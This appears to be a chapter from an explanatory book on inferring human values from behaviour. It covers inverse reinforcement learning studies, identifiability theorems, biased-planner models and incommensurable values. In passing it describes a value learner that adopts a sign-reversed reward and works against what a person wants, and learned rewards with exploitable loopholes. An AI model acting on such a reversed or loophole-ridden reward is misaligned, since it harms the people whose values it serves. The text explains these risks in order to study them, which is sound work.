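To compare whole reward functions, the team defined a sharing ratio. They took paths on which a player shares an onion and paths on which she cooks with it, rescaled the learned rewards to a common range, and averaged them over the steps of each path:

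sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing ÷ average reward per step when cooking

If the average is 0.4 on a sharing path and 0.6 on a cooking path, the ratio is about 0.67. The function trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino function, the White function, and the function trained on no sharing. Even the lowest ratio was above zero, because both kinds of path include rewarding moments, such as standing by the onions while holding one.

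A public summary from the University of Washington, where most of the team worked, reports that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions than the other agent. The ratio supports this only indirectly, because it measures what a reward function favours, not how many onions an agent gave away.

### New kitchens, and then money

The team next tested the reward functions, without further training, in six kitchens the participants had never played in. They moved the player, the onions and the counters so that, in three kitchens, reaching the bridge took fewer steps than cooking. It took about as many steps as cooking in one kitchen and more in the other two. The Latino function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both functions had relatively high ratios where helping was quick.

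A more ambitious test used the "keep or donate" problem instead of the cooking game. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have expenses of 1 unit (with a probability of 0.8) or 2 units (0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

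On average, the first agent earns about 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The second earns about 0.25 and spends 1.2, so without donations it is nearly always broke.

The first agent's reward came from the cooking game. It received 1 for having money, plus 0.27 (Latino group) or 0.08 (White group) whenever the other agent had money. The team added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent then learned a policy by trial and error over 100,000 episodes.

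A rough calculation shows how these numbers lead to donations. Suppose donating one unit keeps the other agent solvent for one more step but, with probability p, later makes the donor run out one step sooner. That would lower the donor's total reward by 2, the lost reward plus the penalty. Donating is then worthwhile if 2p is less than the reward for helping, which means p below 0.135 with the Latino number and below 0.04 with the White one. Both agents should donate mainly when they can spare the money, and the Latino agent should do so more readily. The team found this pattern, and it held when they doubled the episode length or changed the odds of a large expense.

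But nothing in the program linked onions to money, so the researchers made the connection by hand. They changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource", and kept the same numbers. Unsurprisingly, the agent with the larger number then donated more.

The researchers could have made a different connection, because the Latino function also gave more reward for an onion on the bridge. If they had rewritten that feature as "I have given something away", the agent would have been rewarded for the act of giving, and might have given money to someone who already had plenty. The kitchen data fit both translations equally well. The researchers themselves made the step from onions to generosity in general, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias.

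No people played the money game either, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would donate more than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this, and say that if people didn't behave as the agents did, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People's generosity in one setting may be a poor guide to their generosity in another.

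### What IRL adds to copying

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a program that simply copied each group's moves would also have shared more after watching the Latino players. They argue that IRL has an advantage because a reward function can still apply in situations where the observed moves don't, as in the example of the soup-carrying robot. A copying program would have nothing to copy in the money game, because nobody in the recordings ever donated a coin. People can also inspect a reward function, as the team did when they compared the values of an onion on the bridge.

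That argument is sound, but the team didn't train a copier and test it in the six new kitchens, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Copying can also generalize to some extent if the copier receives the same features. A program that has learned "with an onion in hand, go to the bridge about one time in six" would also work in a rearranged kitchen. The features therefore explain some of the transfer, whichever method uses them.

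### How far the result goes

The study covered one kind of altruism in two groups within one country. Participants received two dollars no matter how many soups they made, so helping lowered their score but not their pay. They had one obvious way to help, whereas people who are asked for help in real life often have to work out what would be useful. The team also didn't ask participants about their beliefs or intentions. One player may have left an onion on the bridge out of kindness, another because the exclamation mark was annoying, and a third because she assumed that sharing was the point of the game.

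Rajesh Rao, the senior author, predicts in the University of Washington's summary that the method would scale with a greater amount and variety of data from each culture, and that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. The paper's claims are more cautious, and it leaves open how much data an agent would need and which new features people would have to add.

Even if the method works, an agent that learns what a group typically does will learn the group's prejudices as readily as its generosity. Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding filters that block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what the filters block, which brings back some of the hand-written values the method was supposed to replace.

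### Values that the features leave out

Players could see both scores and the remaining time throughout the game. None of the 18 numbers records either of them.

This matters because the team suspected that the reward functions might capture fairness as well as altruism. A player who cares about fairness might take 30 per cent of her onions to the bridge when she is winning and 2 per cent when she is losing. If she spends half her time in each position, she shares 16 per cent overall. A learner that can't see the score will find a reward that produces 16 per cent in both positions, which makes her look mildly generous all the time. This is wrong in both cases, and observing her for longer wouldn't correct it.

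As with the robot that had no way to register the rug, a system cannot learn a value that depends on a difference it cannot represent. For any two situations s and t:

if features(s) = features(t), then reward(s) = reward(t)

Unlike AlphaZero's games, the recordings contain evidence about what people value, but the learner loses some of it in step 3, when it reduces each moment to 18 numbers.

Adding the score to the list would fix this case, but somebody has to think of it first, and no one can list in advance everything that people might care about. The alternative is to let a large neural network find its own features. Oliveira and colleagues note that this makes the reward function harder to inspect. The network's features may also not match the distinctions people make.

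### Which actions resemble each other

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked how much this matters. They motivate the question with a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot steals some candy and the owner objects, it should conclude that other kinds of theft are bad too, without trying each one. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

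They represented similarity as a number for each pair of actions. Suppose the robot knows the scores of two actions, a and b, and has to predict the score of a third. In their simplest case, with the variance of the scores set at 1, the prediction is

predicted score = c × (score of a + score of b) ÷ (1 + d)

where c is the similarity of the new action to each of the known ones, and d is the similarity of the known ones to each other. Say that stealing candy scores −1, taking coins from a till scores −2, and d is 0.5. The new action is pocketing a tip that somebody left for a waiter. If the robot sees the resemblance as strongly as its owner does, with c = 0.75, it predicts −1.5. If c is only 0.25, perhaps because the robot groups actions by where they happen, it predicts −0.5 and may have to pocket a few tips before it learns better. Both robots received the same feedback. Wynn and colleagues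 also show that mistakes about how new actions resemble old ones do more damage than equal mistakes about how the old ones resemble each other.

The researchers first tested this in more than 2,300 simulations. An agent chose among 50 imaginary actions with moral scores from −3 to 3, using similarities between the actions that the researchers had corrupted to varying degrees. The closer its similarities were to the correct ones, the better it did. Across the three learning methods they tried, this closeness had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 with the average score and −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral actions. Agents with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

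Next, people rated 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", for morality and for similarity to one another. Each agent took its similarity scores from a language model, usually one that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The agent had 1,000 turns to learn from feedback on 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. Agents whose similarity scores were closer to people's made better choices in both phases. Every model improved when the researchers gradually shifted its similarity scores towards the human ones, so other differences between the models are unlikely to explain the result.

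The pattern held for most of the ten qualities that people rated, which included honesty and fairness. An exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human similarities no longer worked best. So no representation suits every task, but learning what people value is easier with one that resembles theirs.

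The raters were English speakers in the United States, and all 50 actions came from one category of an existing dataset, so the experiment covers a small part of what people care about. It was also too easy for language models. When Wynn and colleagues had nine of them play the game directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its average score dropped to 0.1. Representation no longer seems to limit such models when actions are described this plainly.

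### What the person has noticed

A learner with excellent features can still infer the wrong values if the person it watches is using different features. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that she knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her, when more likely she hasn't noticed the lane.

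Standard IRL makes that mistake because it assumes that people plan with a correct picture of their surroundings. Rane and colleagues instead jointly infer what the person wants and the simplified picture of the world she planned with.

The longer example is about Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some layouts she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings, but she doesn't know they are unlocked. Suppose we watch her in three layouts. In one, both places are within easy reach and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, the bakery lies behind the buildings and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that when she can see a way to both, she picks the one she likes less 10 per cent of the time.

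An observer who assumes that Alice knows every route will conclude that she made two mistakes if she prefers the bakery and one if she prefers the restaurant. The probability of her choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 in the first case and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 in the second. Starting from even odds, the observer ends up 90 per cent confident that she prefers fast food.

A second observer thinks Alice is as likely not to know about the unlocked buildings as to know about them. If she doesn't know, the restaurant was the only option she was aware of on two of her visits, so those visits give no evidence about her taste. The remaining visit has a probability of 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she doesn't. Adding these to the earlier figures gives 0.909 against 0.181, so this observer is 83 per cent confident that she prefers the bakery.

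Rane and colleagues ran the comparison in small mazes and found the same pattern. When the simulated walker knew about the shortcuts, both methods worked equally well. When it didn't, and its favourite goal was out of reach in two of every three mazes, standard IRL inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. They also asked 100 people to watch the same routes and judge what the walker knew and wanted. Their answers were much closer to the joint method's than to standard IRL's.

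They also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

loss ≤ g × R ÷ (1 − g)² × D

Here R is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, and g, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The factor g ÷ (1 − g)² is 90 when g = 0.9 and 9,900 when g = 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large loss of reward in tasks where distant consequences matter, although the formula gives an upper limit and the typical loss may be far lower.

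In these experiments the researchers knew what the walker might have missed, but a learner watching people in a real city would have to generate its own hypotheses about what they had failed to notice.

The cooking game may have had this problem. Before starting, participants had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. Oliveira and colleagues don't mention testing whether participants could use the bridge. Someone who never shared may have been selfish, or may not have worked out what the green square was for. The jump in sharing after the second round is also ambiguous, because people who had received onions had a reason to be grateful but had also just seen how the bridge worked.

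### Learning what a value means, and then how much it counts

Nothing in the cooking game's reward functions is labelled "altruism". The researchers gave that interpretation to a number attached to the other cook's onion. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with named values and divides the learning into two stages. The system first learns what each value means in a particular setting, using experts' judgments of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. Then it watches somebody act and infers how much weight she gives each value.

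The first stage uses comparisons because watching people choose isn't informative enough. If someone always picks action a over b and c, her behaviour doesn't show whether b is better than c, and a definition of a value should also rank those two.

In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Her totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway even though the city is faster. An observer who saw only her choice might conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

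The team tested the method on simulated agents. In one setting, firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives no matter what. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned meanings ranked pairs of behaviours correctly more than 98 per cent of the time, and the second stage recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated one agent's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

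The other setting was a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The system learned the meanings of the three values almost perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the system inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still led to equally good routes. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about time and one who cares about the environment often take the same route, and the system can't always tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

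The learner had three advantages that it would not have when learning from people. The simulated agents really did act on weighted sums of the named values, the learner had the relevant features from the start, and it worked from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour.

A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), groups people by their preferences. Oliveira and colleagues had sorted people by ethnicity before any learning began, although ethnicity predicted little about how much an individual shared. The companion paper's algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, a few sets of weights on those values, and which set to assign to each person. It also learns a policy for each group. The researchers developed and tested it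 in simulated settings.

Choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off between two measures. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which a person's group ranks the two options as that person would. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Giving everyone their own group would make representativeness perfect, but conciseness would fall almost to zero if any two people had nearly the same priorities.

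Both 2026 papers assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. That may be reasonable in a field like medicine, where the profession has settled many of the meanings. It is less safe for a value like fairness, which the first paper notes can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. In the cooking game, a player who thinks fairness means dividing the work equally would send onions across the bridge because the other cook has further to walk. A player who thinks it means give and take might reasonably wait until the other cook had done something for her.

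## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

The cooking-game agent's features left out the score, and Alice's observer had to guess which routes she knew about. But a learner could have the right features, know everything a person has noticed, and predict without error what she would do in any situation, and still be completely wrong about what she values.

The difficulty is identifiability. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would single it out. How far behaviour narrows down a person's reward function depends on what the learner may assume about the person's rationality.

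### Many rewards fit one rational agent

Ng and Russell's version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes an optimal agent, but they noted that even this leaves the reward function open. A reward function explains the agent's behaviour if, in every situation,

long-run value of the action taken − long-run value of any other action ≥ 0

Many functions pass this test. If a perfectly rational woman helps her neighbour instead of doing her own work, helping could be worth 2 to her and work 1, or 100 and 1. A function that is zero everywhere also passes, because if she cares about nothing, helping and working are both worth zero to her and she has no reason not to help.

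Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the ambiguity that matters from the ambiguity that doesn't. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, never changes what a rational agent does. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 lead to the same choices everywhere, much as prices in cents and prices in dollars do. (They set the zero function aside too. No experiment can rule it out, so they only ask a learner to recover the rewards of agents that care about something.)

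The rest of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments, and experiments can reduce it. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, somewhat less than x and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching it in one maze can't show which explanation is right. A maze with different walls shows that y has some value too, and another shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, reaching y seven steps sooner is worth it only if the reward of y is at least 21 per cent (0.8 to the seventh power) of the reward of x.

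An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few tests. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying in it and gambling between the best and worst states, halving the range of possible odds after each answer. If the agent accepts a 70 per cent chance of the best state but refuses 69 per cent, the state is worth about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One environment can test many states at once, so 22 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 64 states to within a thousandth.

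Nobody can do this to people, and Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic. In a more restricted experiment, they could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimated value of at least one square was off by more than 5 points, even in the best of 1,300 set-ups. A series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked better.

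All of this depends on the agent being rational in every maze. If it once took a detour by mistake, the learner would conclude that it liked something along the way.

### When the planner is unknown too

People do take detours by mistake, and their mistakes aren't random. They put things off, misjudge odds and forget. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it doesn't know in advance how rational the person is. They split the person into two parts. The reward function, R, holds what she wants. The planner, p, is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her rationality and all her biases. The learner only ever sees the result:

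policy = p(R)

Inferring values from behaviour alone is a bit like trying to identify two whole numbers when you know only that their product is 12. They might be 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or −3 and −4, and studying the number 12 further won't show which pair is correct.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the policy no matter which reward function it receives. Observing behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

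If the woman always helps her neighbour, for instance, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| How she plans | What she wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | Helping is worth 1, work 0 | Helps |
| Takes the worst action | Helping is worth −1, work 0 | Helps |
| Helps regardless of what she wants | Anything, or nothing at all | Helps |

Watching her in more environments would not help, although it did with the rational agent. For a planner p, −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals cancel in −p(−R), which therefore equals p(R) in every environment.

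The noisy-choice model has the same weakness. In that model, the odds that she helps depend only on b times the difference in value between helping and working. An observer who knows only that b is positive can't distinguish a reliable person who cares a little from an erratic one who cares a lot, but can still learn which option she values more. If b could also be negative, even that would be uncertain. With b = −1, the woman is more likely to take the option she values less, so the chance that she helps is only 0.27 under hypothesis A (that she values helping more) and 0.73 under hypothesis B. Three afternoons of helping then lower the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.05, whereas with b = 1 they raised it to 0.95.

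An observer that gives each value of b a probability still cannot learn from behaviour which value is right. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent sure that b = 1 and 10 per cent sure that b = −1. Its confidence in A is 86 per cent after three afternoons of helping and 90 per cent after a thousand, and never goes higher. Its confidence that b = 1 stays at 90 per cent throughout, because a sensible woman who prefers helping and a perverse one who prefers working would spend their afternoons identically.

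A machine that acts on the wrong explanation can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. If a machine must choose once between an action worth 1 and an action worth −1, the wrong choice loses 2, so tossing a coin loses 1 on average. A machine that knows nothing about how the person plans can't guarantee a smaller average loss.

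### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists always have more than one explanation that fits their data, and they deal with this by preferring simple ones. Infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, for example, but a scientist will usually choose a simple curve. In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem when the task is to infer values from behaviour.

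They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument goes as follows.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can also produce it, since you only have to apply one to the other. So the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. "Ignore the reward and follow this policy" is one example.
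3. So each of those pairs is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Suppose the shortest pair of planner and reward function takes a million bits, extracting the policy from it takes another 50, and turning that policy into a planner that ignores its reward takes 100. That planner and a reward of zero then take at most 1,000,150 bits together, so a learner that prefers short explanations has almost no reason to reject them. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because ignoring a reward function is quick.

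(The argument needs a reasonable programming language. In a language contrived so that a single character stood for the true pair, the true pair would of course be the shortest.)

The learner would still find the right answer if the shortest pair were the one people would consider reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is much longer, though they call this a conjecture and don't prove it. It has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Even a complete record of what people pay doesn't include the judgement that the digits are a bad reason to pay more and better taste is a good one. That judgement is extra information, and it also varies. In a study they cite,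 Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

This part of the argument has a gap. A reasonable pair may take a lot of information to specify, but no more than the policy does. People's behaviour comes from brains that, at least roughly, have goals and make plans. If the shortest way to generate that behaviour is to write down the goals and biases and compute the behaviour from them, then the reasonable pair is the shortest, and the pairs in the table are slightly longer because they have to be constructed from it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. That is weak evidence, and the question seems open.

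The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. It differs from the true pair by two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function. These take only a handful of bits, so the two pairs have nearly the same length, and nothing guarantees that the true one is shorter. Adding two cancelling minus signs to a law of physics is harmless, because a physicist uses the whole theory and the signs still cancel. But a value learner discards the person's planner, keeps her reward function, and maximizes it with a planner of its own. If it learned the reversed pair, the minus sign on the reward function is no longer cancelled, and the learner will work hard to give her the opposite of what she wants.

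### Assuming that people are roughly sensible

The obvious response is to rule out perverse planners by assumption, as IRL methods do in practice. For example, the noisy-choice models in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allow only positive values of b. Under this assumption, a woman who keeps helping her neighbour probably likes helping. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to the assumption, but they argue that it can't come from the observations. They call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as acting sensibly. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where she is going wrong.

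Nobody knows how many of these assumptions a machine would need. Excluding the pairs in the table isn't enough, because a learner can combine them. For instance, it could assume that the woman plans perfectly on weekdays and acts out of habit at weekends. That explanation fits her behaviour just as well, and none of the exclusions rules it out.

Even a correct human model can leave the answer open. Most IRL methods assume that each step of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same factor. Research in psychology and economics suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kt) of its full value. One consequence is that people change their minds as time passes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that is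 worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks good from the front desk:

−1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1

Once she has the membership, exercising looks bad:

−16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1

The same reward function can then produce three different behaviours, depending on how she handles the conflict. If she always sticks to her plans, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't expect her change of heart, she buys the membership but goes home. If she does expect it, she never buys the membership.

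It also works the other way round, with two reward functions behind one behaviour:

| | Buy membership | Exercise | Go home after buying | Enjoy the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 |
| Second reward function | 19 | −56 | −40 | 30 |

A woman with the second function loves buying memberships but dislikes both exercising and going home afterwards. At the front desk, she values the full plan at 19 − 28 + 10 = 1, as before. Once she is a member, she values exercising at −41 and going home at −40, so exercising is again worse by 1. However she handles this conflict, she acts exactly as she would with the first function.

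Suppose a machine plans for her with a steady discount of 0.9 per step. Under the first function, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the machine sends her to the gym. Under the second, it is worth 19 − 50.4 + 24.3 = −7.1, so the machine sends her home. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, every reward function has a counterpart that fits the person's behaviour equally well but leads the machine to act differently, unless the machine discounts the first step exactly as the person does. Even with a precise model of how she discounts and unlimited data from that environment, a learner could be unable to determine which advice to give. Observing her in a different environment might distinguish the two functions, as different mazes did for the rational agent.

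### How wrong the human model can be

In practice, the learner's model of the human will also contain errors, because no one has a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that such an account would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. The important question is whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inferences go wrong.

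*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier result by the same pair about the noisy-choice model. The model leads to the right optimal behaviour only if the person takes the best actions most often. It can still do so if she is more or less erratic than it assumes.

Suppose helping is worth 1 more than working, and the woman helps on 60 per cent of afternoons, not on the 73 per cent that the model predicts with b = 1. A learner that fits the model to her anyway infers a difference of 0.41. That is too small, but it has the right sign, so helping still comes out ahead. (The size could matter in a new situation. If helping also required a bus journey that costs her 0.5, the true difference would justify the trip and the inferred one wouldn't.)

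A man who means to go to bed at eleven but stays up until one on five nights out of seven is, by his own standards, choosing the worse option more often than the better one. A system that learns from his behaviour will infer that he prefers staying up, and more nights of data will only make it more confident. Many of the biases that psychologists study produce systematic errors of this kind.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, as the movements of an arm do, arbitrarily small errors in the human model can, in the worst case, produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models sometimes led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that a mistaken list of the person's options, like the one held by the observer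 who hadn't heard about the power cut, can be catastrophic in some cases.

### Learning the biases from examples

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to replace risky assumptions about people with data. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, in one method Shah's team trained a neural network with a built-in planner on examples that paired a known reward function with the policy it had produced. The network learned how a certain kind of agent, with its biases, turns rewards into actions. Given a new agent's policy, the system then searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce that policy.

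This method gets around the theorem because someone supplies the reward function, which the learner can combine with the policy to work out the planner. But it has only run in small worlds where the program can list every situation in a table, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues themselves found significant practical difficulties.

Schwarzer and colleagues do without the planner altogether. One part of their network condenses recordings of behaviour into a description of the task, and another part combines that description with a situation and predicts the reward there. Training reduces the average of

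(predicted reward − true reward)²

over many tasks. They call this supervised reward inference. It treats a person's behaviour as a sign of what she wants, which needn't be an attempt to get it.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The recordings were bad on purpose. In some, the arm moved at random much of the time. In others, it reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme cases was the mirror image of the goal. In another set, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the arm only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. A new policy trained on the rewards inferred from those gestures scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself. Training on the true rewards gave 0.90, and three methods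 that imitate the recordings scored 0 or less.

An arm that reaches for the mirror image of its goal is close to the perverse planner in the table. The network could handle such errors because it had learned from its training examples how such an arm's movements relate to its real goal. Random movements did more harm than consistent mistakes because noise destroys information that is still recoverable when the mistakes are consistent.

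Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with a powerful enough network and unlimited data, the method approaches the best inference that the recordings allow. The proof assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The method also needs many examples. On a harder set of recordings, in which the arm circled the wrong place, the score on the pick-and-place task fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the team cut the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. When the labels did not cover places that the robot later explored, the learned reward sometimes had loopholes, as the frozen reward models for Atari games did.

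The labels are a bigger problem for human values. In these experiments, they came from the simulator, where every goal was known. An experimenter could get labels for people by assigning them goals, such as reaching a flag in a maze, and recording what they do. But applying the result to their own lives would require assuming that they make the same mistakes with their own goals as with assigned ones. A man who puts off his tax return for months may not procrastinate at all in a two-minute maze game. Labelling his own goals directly would require already knowing what he values. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method replaces an assumption about how people behave with an assumption that somebody can supply the labels.

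### Asking people, or looking inside them

Asking the woman whether she likes helping would provide information that her afternoons don't, but her answer is also behaviour. A policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers what she does in every situation, including what she says when somebody asks her a question. Under the planner that seeks the worst, she says that she likes helping when she hates it. Every row of the table still fits her behaviour if we add a column for speech. Her words become evidence of her values once the learner assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

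The assumption that what people say about their values is true is better than most, because it is simple, widely shared, and lets people correct the learner's other assumptions. A man who stays up until one, for example, can say that he wishes he didn't. But the assumption needs exceptions for politeness, lies, and people who don't know themselves well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and other research on how poorly people see their own biases. A learner therefore needs a model of people to interpret the speech it would use to correct that model.

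Another kind of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a full house, kings over tens. Her opponent is betting very confidently, but he can only beat her if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to seduce him, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

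Her reasoning would show which explanation is right. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above a half, she is after the money. If she estimates it from his behaviour and calls because it is below a half, she is after him. So evidence about how someone thinks can distinguish between explanations that fit the same actions. When the player is a program, though, this depends on its variables meaning what their names suggest. A brain's variables have no names, so someone would have to work out which activity represents the odds and which represents the man across the table.

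### Values that do not fit on one scale

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that people have a reward function at all. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty often have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, it either ranks one higher or ranks them equal. If Berlin is right, some outcomes can't be ranked this way, so no single function can represent what people value.

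The first row of the table shows that every policy fits some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Finding a reward function that fits a person's behaviour is therefore not evidence that it describes their values.

A woman must choose between staying near her sick father and taking a job abroad that she has wanted for years. She doesn't think either option is better. Then the employer offers slightly more pay. If the two options had been equal, the extra pay would make the job better, and she would take it. But many people in her position would still be just as torn. For them, neither option was better and the two weren't equal, which can't be true of two numbers.

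The usual technical answer is to give each option separate scores for loyalty and achievement. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Staying might score 10 for loyalty and 2 for achievement, the job 3 and 9, and the same job with a pay rise 3 and 9.1. The better-paid job is then better than the original job but neither better nor worse than staying, which matches what she thinks. The systems that learned the values of simulated firefighters and drivers already keep a separate score for each value, although they then combine the scores into a weighted sum.

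Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the difficulty until the machine has to act. It must then apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person, and he thinks that asking about every decision wouldn't scale. He is right that these are the options, but people have much the same ones. The woman will eventually go or stay, perhaps without ever deciding that one was better, and nobody would conclude that she has no values. A machine also doesn't need to ask about every decision, because it can reject any option that is worse on every count and ask only about serious conflicts. His conclusion allows for this, since he mainly objects to specifications of values that stop changing and thinks that one which stays open to revision might avoid the problem.

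The objection does affect how a learner should interpret choices. Suppose the woman takes the job. A learner that fits weights to her behaviour will infer that 3 × loyalty + 9 × achievement is more than 10 × loyalty + 2 × achievement, and conclude that achievement matters more to her than loyalty. She may not believe that. She had to choose, but her values didn't determine which option to take, and she could just as easily have stayed. A learner whose model of humans doesn't allow for such choices will infer a preference from every one of them.

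## A Minecraft assistant that infers its user's goal

A machine that only observes a person is limited to the evidence she happens to produce. In an assistance game, the machine works with her on the same task, so it can act on a guess, see how she responds and revise it. It still needs assumptions about how people act, because the limits on inferring values from behaviour still apply. One program that works this way helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks.

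### A reward that only the person knows

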